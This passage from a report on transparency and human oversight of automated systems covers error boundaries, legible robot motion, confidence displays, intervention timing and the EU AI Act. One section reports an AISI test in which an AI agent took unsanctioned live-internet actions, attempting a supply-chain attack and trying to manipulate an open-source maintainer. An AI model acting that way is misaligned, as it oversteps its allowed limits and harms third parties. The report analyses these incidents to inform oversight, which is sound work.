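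Sanneman and colleagues tested whether people's understanding and workload vary with these quantities. They used coloured maps to explain reward functions, which assign points to outcomes and so determine what an automated system will try to achieve. One experiment used grids of squares and the other used sets of colours. After exclusions, each had 45 participants, who ranked items by value, planned a high-scoring route, and rated their workload. The maps had one to eight regions, and some deliberately grouped items unhelpfully, so that a map could be complex without being informative.

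Maps with larger errors led to worse rankings in all four conditions. The correlations were −0.83 and −0.97 for the two grids, and −0.47 and −0.40 for the two sets of colours, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Larger errors also led to worse routes on the grids, but not reliably in the colour experiment. In that experiment, the map was separate from the area where participants planned the route, so they had to translate between the two.

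The link between complexity and workload was weaker. It was reliable in only one of the four conditions when each was analysed separately. When the researchers combined the two conditions within each experiment and allowed for differences between participants, it was reliable in both experiments. Participants had no time limit, so the results show that detail takes effort but not how much detail someone can handle in a few seconds.

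The method could still help designers apply both Endsley's and Miller's ideas. They could set a low limit on complexity for the live display and a higher one for the briefing and debriefing, then look for the most informative summary within each limit. To set those limits, they would have to test the summaries on operators doing their usual work at its usual speed.

### Matching the information to the time available

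The table below gives the form of information that seems best for each situation. Some rows are based on expert judgement or research with human teams, because few experiments have varied when people receive the same information.

| Time and tempo | Form of information | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work, with time to discuss it | A briefing on goals, planned steps, the factors the system uses and recent changes | Miller's argument; suggestive results from Pharmer and colleagues |
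| Seconds to act, or several tasks at once | Current state, next action and departures from the plan, on the main display | The National Academies' judgement; navigators took longer to understand decisions when the display included reasons |
| Up to about 30 seconds for each decision, with no other task | Reasons and predicted results, shown by default | Six pooled experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues and their group |
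| Unhurried decisions that vary in difficulty | A short summary, with more detail on demand | Vered and colleagues' experiment, which found faster decisions and similar accuracy |
| No contact during the work | An agreed plan with decision points, then a full account afterwards | Miller's argument, without a direct test |
| After the work, if the same people will use the system again | An explanation of surprising actions, in a debriefing | Strong evidence from debriefings between people; thin evidence for explanations by software |

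## Making the system's next actions and failures predictable

When Heron turns away from its search area, the coastguard operator may need to predict three different things:

- The next action: is Heron flying home or starting on another area?
- The outcome: if it is flying home, will it arrive before the battery runs out?
- Its ability to cope: can it still find a boat if fog comes in?

The National Academies count all three as parts of predictability, along with the uncertainty of any projection. An operator may be able to predict one but not another. Heron's flight plan gives its next action exactly, but it doesn't show whether the camera will find anything. An operator who has often seen Heron fail in fog can predict that it will do so again without knowing its route.

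### Predicting a system without understanding it, and the reverse

Under the maintenance rule described earlier, every aircraft returns at 17:00. After a week, an operator can predict the recall without knowing the rule, but that prediction fails once the engineers move maintenance to the morning. An operator who knew the rule would have known to check the maintenance schedule, while one who had only noticed the pattern finds out when Heron leaves in the middle of a search.

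Conversely, an operator can understand a system without being able to predict it. Suppose Heron also patrols for smugglers, and the planner picks each area at random so that smugglers cannot learn the route. The operator may fully understand the method and the reason for it and still not know where Heron will go next. A line on the display, such as *Next: north channel*, would help where more explanation would not.

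More often, the operator understands the rule but lacks a fact needed to apply it. An operator who knows that strong headwinds cause early recalls still cannot predict one without knowing the wind where Heron is flying.

### Movements that reveal a goal

A person working beside a robot often has to infer what it will do from its movements alone. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Both help people foresee what the robot will do, and so contribute to predictability in the wider sense used by human-factors researchers.

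Something can be predictable and still hard to read. For example, people who know you expect your diary to be in your usual scrawl, so neat handwriting there would surprise them, although it would be easier to read.

Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. The direct path is predictable, but for the first few centimetres it looks much like a reach for the left-hand cup. If the hand swings out to the right first, an observer can tell sooner which cup the robot is reaching for, although the path is longer than they would expect.

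In a fuller account, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned both qualities into scores. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they represent inefficiency as a cost, C. In the simplest case, C is the length of the path. The predictability score falls exponentially as the cost rises:

Predictability = exp(−C(path))

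For legibility, the robot estimates how likely an observer would think each goal at every moment. If the observer has no prior reason to favour one goal, this depends on how much of a detour the movement so far would be on the way to that goal:

P(goal | path so far) = exp(−detour to that goal) / sum of exp(−detour) over all the goals

The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish it, minus the cheapest way to reach the goal from the start. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

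Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) × *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) can be *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement, so that early clues count for more.

Suppose the cups stand 24 cm in front of the hand, one 7 cm to the left and the other 7 cm to the right. Each is 25 cm away, and the cost is 1 per centimetre. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. It moves 3 cm to the right and 4 cm forward, a distance of 5 cm. The right-hand cup is now 20.4 cm away, so the detour is 0.4 cm. The left-hand cup is 22.4 cm away, so the detour would be 2.4 cm if the robot were reaching for that one. The formula gives the right-hand cup a probability of 88%.

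The table compares this start with two others, assuming that the hand then goes straight to the cup.

| First 5 cm | Probability of the right-hand cup | Predictability compared with the direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the cup | 72% | 1.00 |
| 3 cm right and 4 cm forward | 88% | 0.67 |
| Directly sideways | 94% | 0.02 |

The sideways start is the clearest by this formula. A real observer might conclude that the robot had some other goal or had broken down, but the formula includes only the two cups as possible goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set an upper limit on the cost and look for the most legible path within it.

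An experiment with 432 people recruited online tested the distinction between predictable and legible paths. Each video showed a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher than the legible one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible path averaged 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were small.

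HERB was an exception, because people found its curved path at least as expected as the direct one. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each gave a different answer. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The difference for the human reach is also uncertain. The paper counts it as support but prints a p value of 0.28, which would mean it could easily be due to chance. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since the paper also prints 0.45 for another difference that it calls significant.

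The formulas therefore depend on knowing what a particular person considers efficient, and people disagree about how an unfamiliar machine would move efficiently. A robot that takes the most efficient path by its designers' calculations may still surprise the person next to it.

A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, tested how far a robot should exaggerate its movement. Legibility rose at first as the researchers let it exaggerate more, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of the movement. They were more confident and more often right about where the robot was heading when it followed a moderate curve than when it took the direct path or an extreme curve. With the extreme curve, they were also more inclined to believe the robot was heading for neither object.

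International collision rules already apply a similar idea by telling ships' officers to make a change of course large enough for another vessel to notice readily, because a series of small turns might get the ship clear without showing anyone what the officer intends. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports results from a physical task that people shared with a robot. These results suggest that predictable and legible motion improve performance, make the work more fluent and increase trust or comfort.

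Movement can also show what a robot is unable to do. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviews work by Kwon and colleagues on robots that communicate that they can't do a task, including what they were trying to do and why they failed. A robot can do this only if it has detected the problem. People have to learn for themselves when to expect failures that a system doesn't detect.

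### Learning where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. An operator who knows this boundary can accept the system's advice where it is reliable and check it where it isn't. Two equally accurate systems can be very different to work with if people can learn the error boundary of only one.

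Bansal and colleagues identify two properties that help people learn a system's error boundary. A parsimonious boundary is simple to state. For example, *wrong for older patients with high blood pressure* is simpler than *wrong for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure*. A non-stochastic boundary is consistent, so the system always fails on one side and never on the other.

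They tested these properties with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to mark each object as defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a button to compute the correct answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random, so workers could not learn the job itself and could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

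With these payoffs, a worker should accept a recommendation only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. A worker who accepted every recommendation from a system with 80% accuracy would earn nothing over 100 objects, because 80 gains of 4 cents would cancel 20 losses of 16 cents. With the same system, a worker who knew the error boundary would earn $3.20.

Marvin was wrong about every small circle, and one worker's record shows how people learned this. After accepting a wrong recommendation about a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. After several losses, the worker started overriding those too, but then accepted another wrong recommendation on a red one. The worker took about 45 rounds to settle on the right rule and follow it consistently.

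On average, workers came closer to the best possible score as they played. They did better when one combination of features described Marvin's errors than when two did, and worse when the objects had more features. For a given number of features, workers did better when the condition for an error had more parts, such as *small, red and circular* instead of *small*. This result fits less well with the case for simple boundaries. A longer condition is harder to state, but fewer kinds of object meet it, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the result to the errors being more specific.

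Workers learned much better when Marvin's errors were consistent. In some versions of the game, Marvin was always right outside the error condition and wrong 70% or 85% of the time within it. Workers improved in these versions, though more slowly when Marvin was less consistent. In another version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time within the condition and 15% of the time outside it, and the share of workers making the right choice stayed near 50%.

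That last boundary was harder to learn, and even workers who learned it perfectly would have gained much less from it. Outside the condition, accepting a recommendation would have earned them 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents if Marvin had always been right there.

The experiment had 25 workers in each condition, and the researchers discarded those who scored in the bottom quarter to remove people who were not trying. This may also have removed people who tried but could not work out the pattern, so the results probably make learning look easier than it is. Real operators also make fewer decisions of one kind in quick succession and seldom find out immediately whether the system was right.

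Failures can look random to an operator even when they follow an exact rule. Suppose Heron's camera software fails whenever the humidity is above 95%, but the operator's screen shows only whether there is fog. The operator will see the software work on some foggy nights and fail on some clear ones. If the designers added humidity to the display, the operator could learn the rule without any change to the camera software. Other failures really are irregular, because the outcome depends partly on chance or the system lacks relevant information.

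Bansal and colleagues recommend considering the error boundary when choosing between models, even if that means accepting a slightly less accurate one. There is still little evidence on how much accuracy to give up. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

### When an update moves the failures

An operator who has learned where a system fails may find that the next version fails elsewhere. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

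Compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

Suppose the old model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 90, but the new one fails in 8 cases that the old one got right. Both are right in 72 cases, so compatibility is 72/80, or 0.90. The new model corrects 18 of the old model's 20 failures and makes 10 mistakes. Eight of those 10 are in cases where the operator has learned to rely on the system.

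The next table uses the payoffs from the assembly-line game. It assumes the operator knew the old error boundary perfectly and always gets the right answer when checking a case.

| | Old model | New model, old expectations | New model, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Cases checked | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $1.60 | $3.60 |

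The more accurate model halves the operator's earnings until the operator learns its new failures. The operator also keeps checking 18 cases that no longer need checking. A different update with the same 90% accuracy could correct 10 old failures and introduce none. Its compatibility would be 1.00, and an operator with outdated expectations would still earn $3.20.

In earlier experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate but less compatible update can hurt a team's performance. They suggest training the new model with an extra penalty for mistakes in cases the old one handled correctly. This may sacrifice some accuracy for compatibility, a trade-off that makes most sense when people have long worked with the old model and mistakes have serious consequences.

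The score counts every case equally, so eight harmless new failures affect it as much as eight dangerous ones. It also doesn't measure how hard the new failures will be for the operator to learn. If all eight involve wooden boats, a short briefing can warn the operator. If they have nothing obvious in common, the operator may have to check far more cases than before, even though the score is the same.

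### Uncertainty in the case at hand

Knowing a system's error boundary is useful only if the operator can tell which side of it the present case is on. If the system can estimate its own uncertainty, it can show it. The National Academies describe four places where uncertainty can arise, using a model by Endsley and Jones. On the night of a search, they might be:

- Data: Heron's camera lens has salt on it, or the last radar position is 10 minutes old.
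- Comprehension: the software has detected something warm, but it could be a boat or a group of seals.
- Projection: the boat is drifting, and the software has to estimate where it will be in 20 minutes.
- Decision: Heron may or may not reach the boat before it hits the rocks.

Each source of doubt calls for a different response. The operator could wait for a new radar position, fly lower for a better look, widen the search area, or send a lifeboat as well. A display reading "Confidence: 60%" wouldn't help the operator choose, because it doesn't show where the doubt comes from.

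Even a single figure can be useful if it changes from case to case. Suppose Heron's software identifies boats correctly 95% of the time in clear air and 35% of the time in fog, and a quarter of its searches take place in fog. Its overall accuracy is then 80%. An operator who knew only that figure would trust the software too much in fog and too little in clear air.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots flying in icing conditions with a neural network that helped them detect ice and decide how to respond. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses, so following the wrong advice can be dangerous. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw its continually updated confidence. According to slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, the display showed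 both the current confidence level and its recent trend.

Pilots with the updated display had fewer ice-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The display seems to have encouraged them to abandon bad advice more effectively than a general warning that the aid was sometimes wrong.

Other results on confidence displays are mixed. The National Academies cite studies in which uncertainty information improved performance and others in which it did not increase trust. Selcon found that people took longer to decide when the system showed high confidence in its recommendations, and Endsley and Kiris found that decision time depended on how the display presented confidence. Confidence information had no clear benefit in the ship-avoidance aid that Pharmer and colleagues tested or in the aid in the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland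 and Loft.

Part of the reason is probably how well the figure matches the system's real chance of success. The ship-avoidance aid was overconfident on the hardest problems, so its figures did little to help people spot its failures. The National Academies want better ways to warn operators when a system is near its limits, especially when the system cannot detect those limits itself. An image classifier, for example, may report high confidence about an object unlike anything in its training data. A separate check could warn the operator that the object is unfamiliar, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

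Designers also have to decide when to show such warnings. The NDIA slides summarise work by Okamura and Yamada, who found that cues prompting people to reconsider their trust improved its calibration. The slides recommend showing these cues only when a person's trust is clearly out of line with the system's reliability.

### Forecasting what a language model can do

People have particular trouble judging which tasks a language model will do well. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) describes language models' abilities as jagged, with superhuman performance on some tasks and unexpected failures on others. It argues that mental models formed from conventional machines or human colleagues mislead people. A conventional machine that worked yesterday usually works today on the same input, while a language model may give a different answer.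 A colleague who can write a difficult computer program can almost certainly follow a simple instruction about how to format it, but a language model that can write the program may fail to follow the instruction.

In 2024, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how seeing a model's answer to one question changed people's expectations of its answer to another, using about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. A strong model's good answers can lead people to trust it with questions it will get wrong.

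People also misjudge answers they have already seen. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's internal confidence.

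One remedy is to show people how reliable each model is on the kind of task they are about to delegate. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) derives this information from Chatbot Arena, a large collection of people's judgments about which of two models gave the better answer. Gu's software sorts the prompts by meaning into 30 types of task. For each type, it calculates how often each model won and how often comparisons ended in a tie.

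When a user makes a request, the software classifies the task and shows the user the type, which the user can correct. It then picks the model that wins most often on that type. If ties are common for that type, the software treats the task as risky and can ask a clarifying question or have a second model check the work. It shows the user the reasons for its choice and keeps a log.

In tests on past comparisons, the task types helped predict which model would win and how difficult a prompt was. Nobody used the cues to delegate work, so it is still unknown whether they would improve people's decisions.

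The cues are also easy to misread. A model that wins 70% of comparisons on tax questions may not answer 70% of them correctly, because people may prefer the better-written of two wrong answers. A tie could mean two excellent answers, two poor ones or an ambiguous question, and Gu does not treat the tie rate as a measure of difficulty. Each comparison also involves only a single prompt. An agent working through a long task can fail at a step these comparisons don't cover, so users would need success rates on whole tasks of the same kind.

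### Foreseeing harmful actions

The same user might want to know whether an agent will do something harmful along the way. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that this can be hard to foresee, even for people who test models professionally.

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his blog, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the target uses. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win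 over the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the activity occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. It had also assumed that models with alignment training did not need to be explicitly told not to manipulate people.

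Watching a few attempts might not have corrected that assumption. If each of the 19 instances came from a different attempt, someone who watched five randomly chosen attempts would have had about a 42% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An operator who learns from experience, as the workers did with Marvin, can easily miss a failure that occurs in fewer than one in six attempts.

In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. The earlier technical paper had left unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

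Asking a model in advance whether such an attack would be harmful may not reveal what it will do, because the question leaves out the task, the pressure to complete it and the lack of an easier solution. An overseer would probably learn more by running the model through the whole situation many times, without access to real targets, and counting how often it attacks.

Such counts can go out of date when a new model is released. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. An overseer relying on experience with those earlier models would have expected too few attacks.

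## The argument that overseers need to understand and foresee the system

An operator who expects a harmful action still has to prevent it. An overseer is an operator whose job includes stopping or correcting a system when it goes wrong. The usual argument for transparency in oversight is that overseers can't do this job without understanding what the system is doing and foreseeing what will result. The National Academies say it is widely recognised that people need awareness of an AI system, including its projected performance, to oversee it effectively.

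The argument depends on a chain of steps. To prevent a harmful action, the overseer has to:

1. notice that the system has departed from what it should be doing
2. understand the departure
3. foresee what will happen if nobody intervenes
4. decide to act
5. have the means and the time to act.

Suppose the coastguard has fitted Heron with a life raft it can drop to people in the water. One night Heron leaves its search pattern and descends towards a group of seals, which its software has mistaken for swimmers. The operator has to notice the descent, recognise the mistake, realise that Heron is about to drop its only raft, and decide to cancel. The cancel button then has to work before the raft falls.

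A live display can help with the first three steps by marking the change of task, showing the image the software labelled as swimmers, and showing that a drop comes next. Showing these things early also gives the operator more time. But a display can't repair a dead button, make a bored operator care about the raft, or give the operator permission to overrule Heron.

This limits what transparency can achieve by itself. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the overseer prevents the harm in about 59% of cases. A display that made the first three steps certain to succeed would raise that to 81%. In practice the steps are not independent, since a tired operator will probably do worse at several of them, but the last two can still fail even with a perfect display.

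### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine philosophy, law, psychology and computer science to reach a similar list. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- Causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
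- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation therefore cannot fairly blame an overseer for an accident if it gave them no way to understand the system or no way to stop it. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility vary and may differ from theirs.

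The table matches their conditions to the steps in the chain.

| Step | Condition | What transparency can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Epistemic access, self-control | Alerts and visible changes of task | Rest, and a job that holds attention |
| Understand | Epistemic access | The system's state, reasons and limits | Training and knowledge of the work |
| Foresee | Epistemic access | The next action and its predicted result | Knowledge of facts the system lacks |
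| Decide | Self-control, fitting intentions | Grounds for overruling the system | Authority and motivation |
| Act in time | Causal power | Earlier warning | Working controls and a safe way to stop |

Overseers without causal power may have what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, or a workplace that ignores their interventions by default. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a real case. In 2020, the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, and a clearer account of the algorithm would not have given it that power.

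Understanding can make oversight worse if the overseer has bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The better this person understands the system, the more harm they can do. Conflicting duties can also distort an overseer's intentions, as when a manager must both hire the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating, satisfying work can encourage suitable intentions, but acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad ones.

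The conditions may also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash. These impressions don't show that they actually knew less. Still, an overseer who can't change anything has little reason to study the display.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. Their list is therefore better for finding a missing condition than for deciding how much understanding is enough.

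### Enough time to intervene

Designers can calculate whether the overseer has enough time to intervene. Suppose Heron releases the raft 10 seconds after starting its descent, and nobody can reverse the drop. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice the descent, 5 to understand the mistake and where it will lead, and 3 to cancel. This takes 12 seconds in total, so the operator finishes cancelling 2 seconds after the raft is released.

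If Heron announces the drop 6 seconds before it begins to descend, the same operator has 16 seconds and finishes with 4 seconds to spare. The table compares this with other changes.

| Situation | Notice | Understand | Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4 s | 5 s | 3 s | 2 s too late |
| An alarm makes the descent obvious | 1 s | 5 s | 3 s | 1 s to spare |
| The display shows the image beside the planned drop | 4 s | 2 s | 3 s | 1 s to spare |
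| Heron announces the drop 6 s before descending | 4 s | 5 s | 3 s | 4 s to spare |
| The same announcement, but the operator first needs 27 s to leave another task | 31 s | 5 s | 3 s | 23 s too late |

The 27 seconds in the last row come from research on automated driving. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Biondi and colleagues, which found that people often need about that long to recover from a secondary task before taking over a vehicle. The figure may not apply in a control room, but it shows how quickly another task can use up the extra time an announcement gives an overseer.

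An announcement also works only for actions the system plans, so Heron can announce a drop based on a mistake but not one caused by a broken latch. If Heron announced every turn, the operator would soon stop reading the messages. If it could not plan 6 seconds ahead, it would have to delay every genuine rescue by up to 6 seconds to give the operator time to respond. Making Heron wait for approval would remove the deadline, but swimmers would then have to wait for a busy operator.

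### The out-of-the-loop problem

These times assume that the operator is already watching Heron and can cancel a drop without fumbling, but automation tends to make both less likely. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who only monitor a process lose track of it and lose the skill to control it, so they are slow or clumsy when they have to take over.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why better automation can make the overseer's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including abnormal situations. Operators therefore get the hardest interventions with the least practice. If a plant needs manual intervention once every five years and five crews share the shifts, each crew will intervene fewer than two times in 40 years on average.

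Bainbridge described how lack of practice affects control. Experienced operators change the level of a process smoothly, with few adjustments. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct too far and set the process swinging, and a formerly skilled operator may do the same after a long period of monitoring. The operator then has trouble telling whether a fault in the plant or their own adjustments caused the swings, so a loss of physical skill also makes the situation harder to understand.

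Operators also need an up-to-date understanding of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

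Endsley calls a related difficulty the automation conundrum. Saghafian and colleagues explain that as automation becomes more reliable, operators become less vigilant and less aware of its status, so they are less able to intervene when it fails. They consider transparency crucial to overcoming this. A good display can help operators rebuild a picture of the process faster, but it cannot restore lost manual skill. Bainbridge also doubted that operators would watch a screen showing whether the automation was on target if it almost always was.

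She mostly recommended practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was unthinkable, train on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

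Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies and experience of process plants, not an experiment. The loss of performance is not inevitable, since the nuclear crews described earlier did not show it when they monitored an automated start-up. But their automation stopped and handed over when it could not continue, which is much easier to notice than software that keeps heading towards a group of seals without signalling a problem.

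### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these conditions for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and systems that form part of products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This sense of "transparent" is narrower than the human-factors one because it focuses more on the output and the organisation than on the individual operator. The provider must also supply instructions that include the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, foreseeable risks, and any planned changes.

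The Commission's text of *Article 14* concerns the overseers themselves. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
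- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

*Article 26*, in the Commission's text, adds that deployers must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, the three articles cover most of the chain. The clearest omission is foresight. An overseer who knows a system's limits can foresee some of its failures, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require the system to show its next action or how long the overseer has to stop it. A provider could argue that a stop button and a good manual are enough, although a regulator could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee an action that finishes before they can press the button. Sterz and colleagues identify two further gaps. Article 14 doesn't mention understanding the system's input, and the law contains little that directly addresses overseers' intentions.

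The provision on automation bias is also weak, because a person can know about the bias and still defer to the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A deployer that gives its staff 20 seconds for each case may encourage deference regardless of the provider's instructions. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 14 goes beyond awareness and requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities.

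None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products. Most high-risk systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

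The amending law did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26, but it softened a general duty concerning staff knowledge. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter competence requirement in Article 26 will still apply for overseers of high-risk systems. Its practical meaning will depend partly on standards. In December 2025, guidance from Spain's AI supervision agency described the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development (AESIA, 2025).

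### Checking the output instead

An overseer may not need the second step in the chain, understanding how the system reached its decision. Emilie Roth, who studies how people work with planning software, raised this possibility while chairing a 2019 panel. The panel's introduction, in the National Academies' *Explainable AI, System Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming*, points to successful systems that have opaque algorithms but show enough context around a proposed solution for users to judge its quality themselves. It cites two papers by Roth and colleagues.

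Suppose the planner proposes a search route for Heron and draws it on a map with the wind, the battery reserve and the no-fly zones. The operator can see that the route covers the search area, avoids the zones and gets Heron home. They don't need to know how the planner chose it from thousands of others, because checking a route is fairly easy even though finding a good one is hard.

Sterz and colleagues describe a related method that keeps the system opaque but narrows the human's task. A classifier gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, this gave more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from all possible answers.

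These examples are a good reason not to demand explanations of every decision. They are also compatible with Sterz and colleagues' account, which requires only enough knowledge to reduce the risk. But checking the output has limits:

- The overseer needs to see the output before it takes effect. A route on a map can wait for approval, while a drop already in progress can't.
- The overseer needs evidence that doesn't come from the same mistake. A map that shows the planner's outdated wind forecast will make an unsafe route look safe.
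- Some outputs have no quick test. A police officer who sees that software rates a suspect as likely to reoffend cannot check the prediction against the next two years.
- Approving one output doesn't tell the overseer when the next will be wrong.

Bainbridge argued that a computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the person can check only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person may have no sound basis for that check. This problem applies much more to a reoffending score than to Heron's route, where the operator can still see whether the line on the map crosses a no-fly zone.

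The argument for transparency is therefore more limited when people can check the system's output. If they can test a proposal against the task in time, the display should give priority to the proposal, its consequences and independent facts about the situation. Otherwise, they need to know more about how the system reached the proposal and when it tends to fail.

### Overseers who understand but do not intervene

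A different objection is that understanding may make little difference, because people who understand a system can still be too slow or too deferential to stop it.

This is correct for the fastest failures. Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within a few seconds without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. If a failure develops a little more slowly, well-rehearsed manual responses can keep the process safe while people work out what has happened. Engineers should not use a requirement for human oversight as an excuse to leave out an automatic safeguard.

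Deference is harder to fix by engineering. Experimental evidence suggests that wrong suggestions from AI can mislead even experienced radiologists, but people also defer for ordinary workplace reasons. EDPS notes that operators may be afraid to override a system in case it later turns out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues add that people who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding when they lack a good explanation. A transparent display could give them evidence for the report, such as the image of the seals. The organisation could also remove the imbalance between overriding and accepting by asking for reasons in a sample of accepted cases.

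The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), summarising the EDPS's advice, lists the authority to act independently "without fear of repercussions" among the conditions for effective oversight. Another remedy, better suited to a loan application than to a raft drop, is to have overseers judge the case before they see the system's answer. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think for themselves first partly counters their tendency to follow the system's answer, although they accept the system less readily.

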